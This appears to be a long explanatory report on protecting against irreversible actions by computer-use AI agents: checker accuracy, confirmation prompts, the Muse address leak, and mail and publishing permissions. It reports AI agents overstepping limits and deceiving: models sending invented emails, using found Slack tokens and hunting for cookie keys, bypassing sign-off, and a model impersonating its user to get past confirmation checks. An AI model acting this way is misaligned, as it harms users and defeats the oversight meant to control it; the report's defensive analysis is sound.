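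Later results were better. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the reviewer blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, or 89%. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. A screenshot often doesn't show comparable context, such as whether a shared folder is open to people outside the company.

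Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, including attacks on agents that used a browser through screenshots. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in automatic mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without the reviewer, so the test provides little evidence of how much the reviewer contributed. OpenAI's own automatic review had a clearer effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the success rate of attacks from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%.

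### How accurately checkers classify actions

A reviewer needs a way to decide which actions matter. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024) proposed classifying actions in phone apps by factors including how hard they are to reverse, whether they affect other people, and whether undoing them leaves something behind, such as a confirmation email.

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler scale for 4,939 actions on 193 websites. Trained annotators rated an action as safe if its effects were trivial and immediately undone, low-risk if they were minor, reversible and confined to the user, and high-risk if they were significant or irreversible. Adding an item to a shopping cart was low-risk, while sending an email or posting a review was high-risk.

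The leading models of the time chose the right risk level in less than 60% of cases and caught less than 60% of high-risk actions. Training on the data raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions it caught from 20% to 76%. Without such training, models generally judged better from the accessibility tree than from a screenshot, but after training the screenshot worked better. The trained model caught only 66.8% of high-risk actions on social and entertainment sites, which Zheng and colleagues had kept out of the training data. This is worrying for anyone who wants to prevent unintended public posts.

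These figures are from 2025, and current models would probably score higher on the same data. Rating the button alone can also miss ordinary actions that are harmful in a particular situation. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) gave checkers the user's instruction, the screenshot, the accessibility tree and the proposed action, and asked whether the action was allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best checker, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right in 79.9% of 324 cases.

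It did much worse when the danger depended on the state of the computer. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the browser's history also contains other sites. Deleting everything completes the task but also destroys entries the user never mentioned. On a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to the three possible answers, the best result for actions from such tasks was 0.48, compared with 0.80 across the whole set.

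Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then ran an agent on 45 complete tasks with and without the best checker. Without it, the agent finished 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent again finished 28 safely, and unsafe completions fell only to 15. The checker turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it.

A checker's score on one test may not carry over to another. DeAction, a system that corrects an agent's actions before they run, reached 84% accuracy on the benchmark its developers introduced with it. On another benchmark, OSGuard, the same setup reached 58% accuracy and caught only 21% of the unsafe actions.

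### Checking the task before acting

An automatic check can also test whether the task makes sense before looking for a dangerous button. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) gave agents instructions that contradicted themselves or the screen, such as a request to click the red button when every button was blue. The agents succeeded on more than 70% of normal tasks, but on average they stopped for fewer than 10% of the faulty instructions. Some clicked even after correctly describing the conflict.

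Huang and colleagues told the models to check the instruction against the screen first. They also adjusted the models' internal activity whenever it resembled the pattern that faulty instructions produce. Across five models, this raised the rate of correct stopping by more than 35 percentage points. The largest, Qwen3-VL-32B, correctly stopped on 84.2% of self-contradictory instructions, up from 9.4%, while its success on normal tasks fell by one point. The decision to stop still happens inside the model, so this method only discourages the action.

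*PrecogUI* (2026) describes an agent that simulates the result of an action before taking it and looks for visual anomalies. This check can miss a mistaken purchase, because an order page for the wrong product can look normal. The paper warns against using the check to authorise transactions or other irreversible actions, and recommends explicit confirmation and application-specific safeguards for them.

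TaskVM tracks the state of the task more closely. It records what the user wants changed and what must stay the same, and a separate verifier compares both with new screenshots. It met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent working directly, but took about 2.2 times as long. That is a modest gain for the delay. Checking a screenshot taken after a message has been sent also can't prevent a mistake, only detect it.

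A small experiment in *EnvOS* (2026) illustrates why the timing matters. In a simulated clinic, researchers altered a value the agent had selected, either while the agent could still edit it or at the moment of submission. The agents noticed the change every time. They corrected it in all seven runs where they could still edit, but in none of the three where they had already submitted. In those three, they tried to delete and recreate the record, which the rules prohibited, when they could have reported the error instead.

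### Misses and false alarms

Zheng and colleagues point out that a checker that catches 95% of risky actions still lets one in 20 through. Over a longer period, the chance of a miss grows quickly. Suppose an agent attempts 40 consequential actions in a week, and the checker's errors are independent of one another. The chance that it catches all 40 is 0.95^40, or about 13%. It therefore misses at least one with a probability of

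1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%.

Suppose an agent attempts 40 irreversible actions and a checker catches 95% of them. The checker misses two on average. If misses are independent, even a checker that catches 99% has about a 33% chance of missing at least one. It would have to catch about 99.87% to bring that chance down to 5%.

A missed action does harm only if it was a mistake. If one in 20 of the agent's consequential actions were mistaken, and the checker caught those at the same rate as the others, the chance that at least one mistaken action got through that week would be about 10%. The checker's misses are also unlikely to be independent. A checker that doesn't recognise the paper-plane icon may miss every message sent with it, so some weeks would have many misses and others none.

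Making the checker stricter reduces the misses but creates more false alarms. In Anthropic's tests, the fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the real cases of overreach and stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions. With the second stage added, the misses rose to 17% and the false alarms fell to 0.4%. Anthropic measured these rates in its coding agent, but they give an idea of the trade-off for a computer-use agent that makes 2,000 inputs in a week, 40 of which the checker ought to stop:

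| Checker | Expected misses among 40 | Expected false alarms among 1,960 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | About 3 | About 167 |
| Both stages | About 7 | About 8 |

With the fast filter alone, roughly four in five alarms would be false. If each alarm went to the user, the interruptions could use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, and people who see many needless prompts tend to approve them by habit. Zheng and colleagues found that checkers often raised false alarms for the Checkout button and for the intermediate pages of a passport application, where only the final Submit had any effect.

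When Claude's automatic mode blocks an action, it returns the refusal to the agent, which can try another way, so a false alarm disrupts the task less. But an agent that keeps pursuing the task could then cause the same effect in a way the reviewer doesn't recognise. Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a block, and in Claude Code the session goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. A developer can also be stricter on webmail and payment pages, where a missed action does more harm, by using the fast filter alone there and both stages everywhere else.

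## Asking a person to confirm

When an automatic check cannot determine whether a click is safe, it can ask the user to decide, as Google's does when it requires confirmation. A model can also choose to ask on its own. The two requests may look identical on the screen, but only one enforced by the harness blocks the action until the user answers.

### Who asks the question

Suppose an agent has written an email and the user sees "Shall I send this?" If the model asked because it was trained or instructed to, nothing blocks the click on Send. The model could have skipped the question, or it could misread the answer and click anyway. If the harness intercepted the click and then asked, the click cannot reach the page until the user agrees.

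OpenAI's advice on confirmation has become firmer. The June 2026 version of its developer guide listed when the agent should ask the user and supplied text that developers could paste into the agent's instructions. The current version keeps the list but tells developers to enforce it in their application and in the environment where the agent runs. It adds that a model's request to act does not count as the user's permission, and that instructions to the model "complement these controls but do not replace them".

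If the user refuses one input in a batch, the harness must report to the model which inputs ran and which did not. Otherwise, the model may choose its next step as if it had sent a message that never went out.

For models that write scripts instead of single inputs, OpenAI's sample code prints the whole script and runs it only if the user types "yes". This can stop a script from running, but a user who can't read code would not notice a loop that sends 200 emails. OpenAI calls the sample a conservative demonstration and says a finished product needs rules for particular actions.

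An approval step also has to cover every way the agent could cause the effect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon coding agent, Kiro, that inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. It bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

### OpenAI's three levels

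OpenAI sorts actions by how much involvement they need from the user:

| Level | What the user does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off | Takes over and performs the step | The last step of a password change; getting past a browser's security warning |
| Always confirm | Approves immediately before the action | Sending, posting, paying, deleting; changing sharing settings; installing downloaded software |
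| Advance approval | Explicitly allows the action in the original request | Logging in to a requested site; uploading or renaming files; accepting a site's "are you sure?" warning |

Hand-off is the strictest level because the agent never performs the step. It also needs enforcement, because an agent that only outputs a message saying it is the user's turn can still click.

Most of the irreversible actions are in the middle level, but some uploads cannot be undone either, because an outsider may open the file before anyone removes it. OpenAI partly covers this with a separate rule that the agent must confirm before any upload that changes who can access the data, unless the user has already given narrow, specific consent. The "are you sure?" example also shows that a website's own confirmation box may offer little protection against an agent, because the agent may be allowed to click through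 it.

OpenAI's guidance is that developers should not have the agent ask before a task begins if it can still make safe progress. The June version described the safest default as finishing whatever carries no outside risk and stopping just before the first step that does. If the task is to email a client a quotation, asking just before the email is sent lets the user check the price, which isn't available at the start.

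Sensitive data is the exception, and the agent has to ask before typing it because typing it into a form already counts as transmission. OpenAI also allows one confirmation to cover several risky actions if they are all imminent and well defined.

Asking late means the user can't predict when the question will come, and a refusal may waste the work that led up to it. If the user is away, the harness has to keep waiting, because treating silence as consent would let the action proceed without confirmation.

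### How often Operator asked

When OpenAI released Operator, an early browser agent, in January 2025, it measured confirmations requested by the model itself. It first ran the model without safeguards on 100 requests of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and email management (*Operator System Card*, 2025). The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which users could have reversed within minutes. The other five were an email sent to the wrong recipient, two mistaken bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder set for the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order.

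OpenAI then tested the version with safeguards on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. This version asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that this reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but did not explain the calculation.

The 92% is only the share of cases in which the model asked for confirmation. In the other 8%, it didn't give the user that chance to intervene. When it did ask, the user still had to notice the error, and someone who glances at a medication reminder may well approve the wrong date. Needless questions don't lower the figure, so a model that asked before every click would have scored 100%. The figure is also for a model from early 2025 and doesn't show how often current models ask.

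Operator had one safeguard of this kind that did not depend on the model's judgement. On some sites, including email services, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This meant that someone was probably present while the agent worked, but they may not have been reading.

### What people approve

An enforced gate removes the risk that the agent acts without asking for confirmation, but its protection then depends on how people respond to the request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied this with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The agent attempted 18 actions, 11 that the day's tasks required and seven that were overreach.

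Yan compared three designs:

- *Approval of each action*: 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- *Automatic review*: a model had let eight actions through in advance, and 44 people decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- *Standing rules*: 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

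People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% under automatic review and 39.6% under standing rules. After Yan adjusted for the order of the actions and the differences between them, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Standing rules also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that gap was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The agent completed most of the required actions under all three designs.

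The rules did little because participants mostly used them to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The agent attempted 245 overreach actions in this group. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. Users were asked about the other 199 and approved 133. They had therefore approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that the agent carried out.

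Approval rates varied with the action, but the standing-rules group had the highest rate for all seven:

| Overreach action | Approval of each action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
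| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column includes only people whose rule was "ask". It leaves out those who had already said "never", which could make the rest look more permissive. This omission can't explain the difference in blocking, however, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules stopped.

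Some of these approvals conflicted with the participants' own earlier answers. Before the simulated day, people in the standing-rules group had said "never" to actions that later appeared in 56 of their prompts for overreach, and they approved 24 of those prompts. Other approvals may not have been failures. Someone who accepts an offer of travel insurance has authorised the purchase, even if the original task did not mention insurance. Yan therefore separates what the task authorised from what the person wanted.

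People were reluctant to choose "never" partly because the categories were broad. A ban on spending, for example, would also have stopped the airport ride that the task required. But this doesn't explain why 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for private information. Every action involving private information in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would not have blocked anything the task needed, though people could not have known this when they set the rule. Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, so that feeling is weak evidence of protection.

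Yan's agent made simulated tool calls rather than clicks, and the prompts described each action in plain language. A computer-use agent's harness would first have to infer that description from the screen. The participants also had no money or private data at stake. Yan added more people to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, but the gap between standing rules and approval of each action was slightly larger in the original random sample, at 25.0 points. The study compares whole designs, so it can't show why people with standing rules approved more.

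### Asking too little and asking too much

Users complain when agents ask too little and when they ask too much. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 cases in which an agent handled delegated work in a way its user had not expected. The agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking in 276 of these cases (4.2%), and asked when it should have carried on in 81 (1.2%).

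Complaints about failing to ask were therefore more than three times as common. But people are more likely to post about a deleted file than an unnecessary pop-up, so the failure itself may not be three times as common. The posts also came largely from communities interested in coding. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures those users had met most often did not match the ranking on Reddit.

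Survey respondents considered a single needless question less serious than a single failure to ask. They rated needless questions 1.93 for severity on a scale from 1 to 5, significantly below the other failures. They considered failure to ask more serious than average and harder to notice.

Extra questions take up a lot of time as they accumulate. In Yan's study, people who approved every action spent about 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or roughly eight seconds each. In the earlier example, an agent makes 2,000 inputs in a week, 40 of them consequential. At eight seconds each, approving every input would take nearly four and a half hours, while approving only the consequential ones would take about five minutes. If two of those 40 are mistakes, the user has to find them among 2,000 prompts in the first case and 40 in the second.

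People who face too many prompts start approving them without reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research on automation in which people assigned to check a system's recommendations came to accept them without scrutiny. That research also suggests that the better a system performs, the less prepared its supervisor is to take over. For example, a user who has approved 200 correct emails has little reason to read the next one closely.

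Yan's results probably don't show this effect, since the people who saw the most prompts also blocked the most overreach. But the session lasted only minutes, and seven of the 18 actions were overreach. An agent that is right far more often gives its user much less reason to stay alert, so 59.6% may be too high for a confirmation gate used every day.

### The Muse keyboard sale

Standing permissions spare users some prompts but can cover more than the user expects, as happened with Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta designed it to be more proactive and run longer than typical chatbots.

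Later that month Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a buyer was waiting outside his home at night. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse had accepted an offer, given out Robb's address and written "Yep, I'm here!" from his account. Robb was not available and knew nothing about the deal. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* gives the times from Robb's screenshots: the buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm, received that reply at 9:27 and left at 9:38. The buyer then gave Robb a negative rating.

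Robb had not seen the price before Muse agreed to it, and he called it a lowball offer. Reports disagree about the amount. Mint says that Muse accepted $600 and mentions an error in how the price was displayed, while NDTV Profit reports a listing price of CA$15.

The cause was a permission he had given during setup. Muse offered him "Allow One Time" or "Allow Always", according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. He chose "Always", expecting Muse to still ask before accepting an offer. Instead, the permission let Muse answer all later Marketplace messages with the information he had supplied. According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, the replies followed a template containing the pickup address.

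Meta executive David Singleton said that whenever the company had looked into similar reports, it found that Muse had done what the user told it to and had "correctly asked for permission". After reviewing the records, Meta said it had found no breach of its privacy controls, and it promised to make the permission prompt clearer. But Muse wrote to Robb that he had approved the pickup location and the automatic replies separately, that it had wrongly combined them, and that it had never asked for consent to share the address. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one fits the reported settings.

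Muse has a gate outside the model, a component called Sentinel that the agent cannot override, according to SiliconANGLE. Sentinel checks whether an existing permission covers each outgoing action and prompts the user only if none does. Once the user had chosen "Allow Always", that permission would have covered every reply, so Sentinel could have let the address through while working as Meta built it.

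Robb's single click covered several decisions: whether to answer buyers, who should get his address, what price to take and when to meet. OpenAI's rule against bundling unclear future steps into one confirmation is meant to prevent this. OpenAI's list would also have required approval for each message to a buyer, and for disclosing the address unless Robb had specifically consented to that use.

Robb then told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test it. Muse gave the address to five people. His instruction could only discourage the disclosure, and if a standing permission still covered it, Muse would not have had to ask him to confirm. Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare* reports that he later cut back the agent's access to his apps considerably. It also mentions another case, in which Muse offered a price $100 below the user's minimum,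 an error that Meta acknowledged.

Narrower permissions would keep much of the convenience. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), users can choose whether the agent may only read their email or also send it. A seller could let an agent answer questions about a keyboard's condition while the harness holds any message that contains an address or accepts a price. Yan suggests that a system could learn such limits from repeated approvals. For instance, it could propose a standing permission for one familiar recipient but still require approval for messages to anyone new.

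### What the prompt has to show

OpenAI asks for three things in a confirmation: the action, the risk, and how the agent will apply the data or change. For sensitive data, the prompt must also name what the agent will share, who will receive it and why. For the irreversible actions of an office or household agent, that comes down to four items, which a bank's app typically covers in part when it shows the payee and the sum:

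| Item | Too vague to judge | Specific enough |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | "Send to the client?" | The full address, or the list's name and its 215 members |
| Content | "Send the quotation?" | The final text, the attachment and the quoted price |
| Amount | "Complete your order?" | The total with delivery, the currency and any renewal |
| What cannot be undone | "Are you sure?" | "You can cancel for ten seconds. After that, recipients keep their copies." |

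The harness should take these details from the page wherever it can, because the model's summary may repeat the model's mistake. The Operator system card describes a test in which an email contained an instruction to take a survey. Operator asked its user before going ahead, which OpenAI presents as a successful defence. But Operator described the survey as one "that you requested me to complete", and a hurried user could have assumed they had made the request and forgotten it. Seeing the sender's address and the text of the email would have helped the user decide better.

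An approval should cover only what the user saw. If the agent changes the recipient, the text or the amount afterwards, the harness has to discard the approval and ask again. Detecting such changes is easy for a harness that can read the fields of a compose window. One that works from screenshots alone can at least show the user the final screen and mark the button the agent will click, although a long message or the members of a mailing list may not fit on that screen.

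Even a complete confirmation prompt relies on what the user knows. If an agent has typed €4,800 into a quotation instead of €8,400, showing the price helps only a user who remembers the correct one. The harness could show the figure from the price list beside it, but only if a programmer has specified where to find that figure.

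## Sending email and messages

A user can correct a wrong price in a draft quotation in a few seconds, but can only send an apology once the client has received it. Programs and people can hold the message at several points before it arrives, but most of these come before the click on Send or within seconds after it.

### From draft to inbox

An email passes through five stages:

1. *Draft.* The text sits in the user's mailbox, where the agent, the harness or the user can still change or delete it.
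2. *Send.* The click on Send is the commit point. Gmail then waits 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*.
3. *The sender's server.* An organisation's mail server can refuse the message or hold it for a moderator.
4. *The recipient's server.* Once this server has accepted the message, the sender no longer controls that copy, except in the limited cases where recall works.
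5. *Reading.* Recall may still remove the message, but the recipient knows what it said.

A check before Send has to cover the recipients as well as the text, because typing the text can change the recipients. In Gmail, typing "@" or "+" and a contact's name in the body can add that person to the email, and entering a contact label in the address field adds everyone with that label.

A check that looks only for a Send button will also miss several other ways of sending:

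| Way of sending | Input that commits | Time to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Button | Click on Send | The provider's undo period, if it has one |
| Keyboard shortcut | Ctrl+Enter in Gmail and Outlook | The same |
| Chat box | Enter | Usually none, although some services let the sender delete the message later |
| Scheduled message | Click on Schedule | Until the chosen time |
| Calendar invitation | Saving or sending an event that has guests | Usually none, and a cancellation is another message |

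In a chat box where Enter sends the message, a harness that types each line break as Enter can send a three-paragraph message as three messages, the first of them before the agent has written the rest. An email forwarding rule is harder to notice, because the agent creates it once and the mail service then forwards later messages without another click.

### Emails that nobody asked for

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 said that the model was at times too eager when working through a graphical interface, and that in rare instances it had sent unauthorised emails to complete a task.

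The Opus 4.6 system card describes a test in which Anthropic altered simulated computers so that the intended way of doing each task could not work, then watched whether the model consulted the user or found a way around the obstacle. In one task, the user wanted an email forwarded, but it was not in the inbox. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote the email itself, using invented information, and sent it.

Every task was impossible by design, so the test shows what the model did when it was stuck, not how often it invents emails in ordinary work. Anthropic's published rates also combine all such workarounds, including creating a missing code repository, so they don't include a separate rate for emails. Still, missing emails are fairly common in real inboxes.

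Unlike earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 kept working around obstacles in graphical interfaces even when the system prompt discouraged it. Sonnet 4.6 was more prone to these workarounds by default and also occasionally sent invented emails, but Anthropic found that changing the system prompt easily reduced the behaviour.

In one case at Anthropic, Opus 4.6 sent a real message. It needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for doing so. It found an access token for Slack, the workplace chat service, on the computer where it was running, and used it from the command line to ask a Slack bot a question. The question appeared in a public channel under the user's name. The message was harmless, and the user had deliberately given the model broad permissions, but nobody had given it a tool for posting to Slack.

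Later models still sometimes impersonate their users. In September, Anthropic described a session in which a user told Claude Fable 5.1 to "post" a code review. A second agent refused to post it without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 then started another agent with a message that claimed to come from the user, said the user had written the review, and told the agent not to ask for confirmation again. The user had written none of it. Claude's automatic mode, a check outside the model, blocked the command. Anthropic's monitoring found few cases like this, but all of this evidence comes from one developer, which publishes more detail about such cases than most developers do.

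### Why a logged-in mailbox is hard to divide

When a user logs in to webmail, the browser stores a cookie that identifies the session and attaches it to every later request. The mail server accepts the same cookie for reading messages and for sending them. Ordinary webmail has no read-only login, so an agent that can read the user's mail through the browser can usually send mail as well.

Programs that connect directly to a mailbox can have narrower access. They use a token, a credential that carries only the rights the user or administrator has granted. The two largest office mail services divide those rights differently.

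Google offers separate permissions for reading Gmail messages and for sending them, but none for drafts alone. The permission to manage drafts also allows sending. A developer who wants an assistant to draft Gmail replies but not send them has to enforce that limit elsewhere, for example in a small program that holds the access token and forwards only requests to save drafts.

Microsoft has separate permissions for drafting and sending email. An app with the *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* permission can create, read, update and delete mail in any mailbox the user may open, but cannot send it. This suits a drafting assistant on a work or school account. The serious drawback is that the app can delete mail, so this permission would not have prevented a loss like the OpenClaw deletions. A read-only permission would have prevented such a loss, but the app could not have created drafts.

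These rights limit only the token, not what the agent does in a browser window where the user is logged in. They restrict a computer-use agent only if its mail window connects through the restricted token and the machine has no other way into the account. An ordinary desktop mail program may not be suitable. Such programs fetch and send mail through the standard protocols IMAP, POP3 and SMTP. Google's *Restricted Scopes* places all use of these protocols under the right that gives full access to the mailbox, which covers reading, sending and permanent deletion.

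An agent without a messaging tool can still send messages if it finds credentials on the computer. In the Slack case, the developer had left out the tool, but the token was still there. During internal use of Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also saw the model respond to a request to fetch Slack messages by searching a computer's files for Slack tokens and for a key to decrypt the browser's cookies. The safest place for such an agent is a separate machine or user profile where the owner has never logged in to anything else.

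### Limits outside the model

Limits on the account or the mail server apply however the agent tries to send:

| Limit | Effect on sending | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|
| No mail account or saved login on the machine | Stops it | The agent can't read mail, so the user has to copy messages over |
| Read-only access | Stops it | The agent can't save drafts or file messages |
| Separate account that can open the user's mailbox but not send from it | Stops mail from the user's address | Little, but the agent's own address needs its own limits |
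| List of allowed recipients | Stops mail to anyone else | The agent can't write to a new client until someone adds the address |
| Moderator for outgoing mail | Gates it | Every message waits for the moderator |
| Delayed delivery | Only delays it | Urgent messages arrive late too |

Giving an agent a separate account can stop it from sending mail from the user's address, but only on some mail services. In Microsoft Exchange, an administrator can let an account open someone's mailbox without letting it send from that mailbox's address. Gmail's delegation doesn't separate these permissions, so a delegate who can read the mail can also reply to it.

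A list of allowed recipients is good at preventing leaks to strangers. An agent restricted to addresses inside the company can't send a confidential contract to a competitor, even if a malicious web page contains instructions to do so. But the list would not have helped with the quotation, because it went to the right client with the wrong price. It also doesn't prevent an agent from sending one colleague's salary details to another.

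A moderator can catch both mistakes. Exchange administrators can write a rule that holds messages from a particular account until a named person approves them. The mail server then enforces OpenAI's rule that the user must always confirm before sending, whatever harness the agent uses. The main drawback is the attention required. Reviewing 40 messages a week at 20 seconds each takes a moderator about 13 minutes, but a client may wait all afternoon for a reply the agent wrote in one minute.

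The moderator's approval has to come from an account that the agent can't open. If the user is the moderator and the approval request arrives in the mailbox the agent is operating, the agent can click Approve. This is plausible. In another case from Anthropic's monitoring, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 passed the check with a quotation that the user had never written.

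Moderation and recipient lists generally need an administrator, so they are practical for companies but not for someone with a personal Gmail account. They also cover only the organisation's own email, so an agent logged in to a chat service or a private webmail account on the same machine can still send from there. Slack and Microsoft Teams let administrators restrict who may post in certain channels, which stops posts to a company-wide channel but doesn't hold direct messages for review.

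Where there is no administrator, the simplest arrangement is for the agent to sort the mail and propose replies through a read-only connection, and for the user to paste and send them. The agent still does most of the reading and writing that people want to hand over, while the user keeps control of sending, the one step that can't be undone.

### Undo send and recall

Gmail waits for the "send cancellation period" in its settings before sending a message, and clicking Undo during that time stops it from being sent. After that, the message cannot be recalled, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. Microsoft's *Recall an email message that you sent in Outlook* describes a similar prompt in Outlook.com, which lasts for as long as the user has chosen.

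Exchange offers recall, which tries to remove a message after delivery. Microsoft put the average success rate at 40% for the old version and more than 90% for its cloud-based replacement. But a successful recall doesn't mean that nobody read the message, because the new version, unlike the old one, can remove messages that people have already opened. And if recall removed 90% of the copies of a mistaken email to 215 colleagues, about 21 people would still have theirs.

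Recall is more limited for messages sent outside the organisation. As late as May 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Cross-tenant Message Recall* (2026) said that users could recall messages only within their own organisation. Microsoft scheduled an extension to other organisations for mid-August, but its *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* explains that the feature is off by default. The receiving organisation has to turn it on and put the sender's organisation on a list, so it will often be unavailable for a misdirected message.

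Recall also fails under some technical conditions. For example, according to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, it doesn't work in Outlook for Windows when several Exchange accounts are set up in the same profile, or for messages sent from a cloud mailbox to a server the organisation runs itself.

### Thirty seconds with nobody watching

Gmail lets users cancel a sent email for up to 30 seconds. If a user has chosen that maximum and the agent takes a step every five seconds, the agent has five more steps after clicking Send before the period ends. If it has sent a quotation for €4,800 instead of €8,400, it needs only one of those steps to click Undo.

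If the undo period lasts five steps, an agent that has emailed the wrong price has time to cancel the message but has no reason to. The next screenshot shows "Message sent" and an Undo link, but probably not the price, and the model presumably believed the price was right, so it will most likely move on to the next task. The harness could make the agent open the sent message and check the price against the price list. This might take three of the five steps, while the same check before sending would have had no deadline. With the shortest setting, five seconds, the undo period ends before the agent's next step.

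The user could notice the mistake instead. Say the user glances at the screen once every ten minutes and needs ten seconds to read the message and click Undo. The glance has to fall within the first 20 seconds after Send, and the chance of that is

20 / 600 ≈ 3%.

A user who checks every ten minutes can catch every message the agent sends only if the delay lasts at least ten minutes and ten seconds. Classic Outlook can delay outgoing mail by up to two hours, but an agent that operates the same copy of Outlook may be able to turn the rule off. A delayed message also goes out even if the user is in a meeting all afternoon, whereas a message that needs a moderator's approval stays unsent until the moderator approves it.

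## Publishing posts and submitting web forms

A wrong price published on a website is harder to correct than one emailed to a client, because the publisher usually doesn't know who has read it and so can't send them a correction. Many publishing systems have a control that most mailboxes lack, an account that can write a post but not publish it. Public web forms often require no account, so any limit on submitting them has to come from something other than account permissions.

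### What remains after deletion

Deleting a post removes it from the site where it appeared, but copies may already exist in places the author can't reach. If the site emails new posts to subscribers, the text is in their inboxes. Feed readers store posts too, and anyone can ask the Internet Archive to save a public page. A follower's phone may still show the first lines in a notification, and any reader can take a screenshot.

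Mastodon, a social network made up of separately run servers, sends copies of a post to the servers of the author's followers. When the author deletes the post, the author's server sends the others a deletion request, but a server that doesn't act on the request keeps its copy.

Deleting a post quickly still limits the damage. Suppose an agent posts something confidential from an account with 5,000 followers, and 1% of them read it in the first ten minutes. Deleting it then may keep the other 4,950 from seeing it, but 50 people have already read it, and the account's owner can't tell which 50. A correction can't be aimed at those 50 either, because it reaches whoever looks at the account next.

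### Accounts that can write but not publish

WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, gives each user a role. According to its documentation on roles and capabilities, a Contributor can write and edit their own posts but can't publish them. An Author can publish their own posts, and an Editor can publish anyone's. A Contributor sees a "Submit for Review" button instead of "Publish", and the submitted post waits in a queue until an Editor or Administrator publishes it.

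WordPress's Contributor role is close to ideal for an agent that writes blog posts. The server enforces the role however the agent tries to publish, and the agent can still do most of its useful work. Contributors can't upload images by default, though, so somebody else has to add them.

The Contributor role is less suitable for an agent that maintains existing pages, because a Contributor can't edit published posts, even their own. An agent that corrects prices on live pages needs a higher role, and with that role its edits go public as soon as it clicks Update. Standard WordPress has no approval queue for such edits, though site owners can install add-ons that provide one.

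An agent can also publish text by commenting. By default, WordPress holds a person's first comment for approval, but once a moderator has approved one, later comments usually appear immediately. Approving one harmless comment from an agent therefore usually lets it post others without review. The site owner can prevent this by requiring approval for every comment.

An approval queue also depends on keeping the two accounts separate. If the user is logged in as an Administrator in the browser that the agent operates, the agent can publish its own draft. A Contributor can also edit a post while it waits in the queue, so the Editor should reread the post just before publishing it.

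For larger changes, the agent can rearrange menus and rewrite pages on a test copy of the site, called a staging site, and a person then transfers the result to the public site. This stops the agent from changing the public site only if the agent has no login there. A copy of an online shop can still contain real customers' addresses and a working connection to the mail server, so a test order could send a real email unless the administrator turns off outgoing mail.

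### Personal social media accounts

Personal social media accounts usually don't separate writing a post from publishing it. Anyone who is logged in can do both, and there is no Contributor role to give to an agent. Facebook group administrators can require approval for members' posts, but a personal profile has no equivalent for the owner's own posts.

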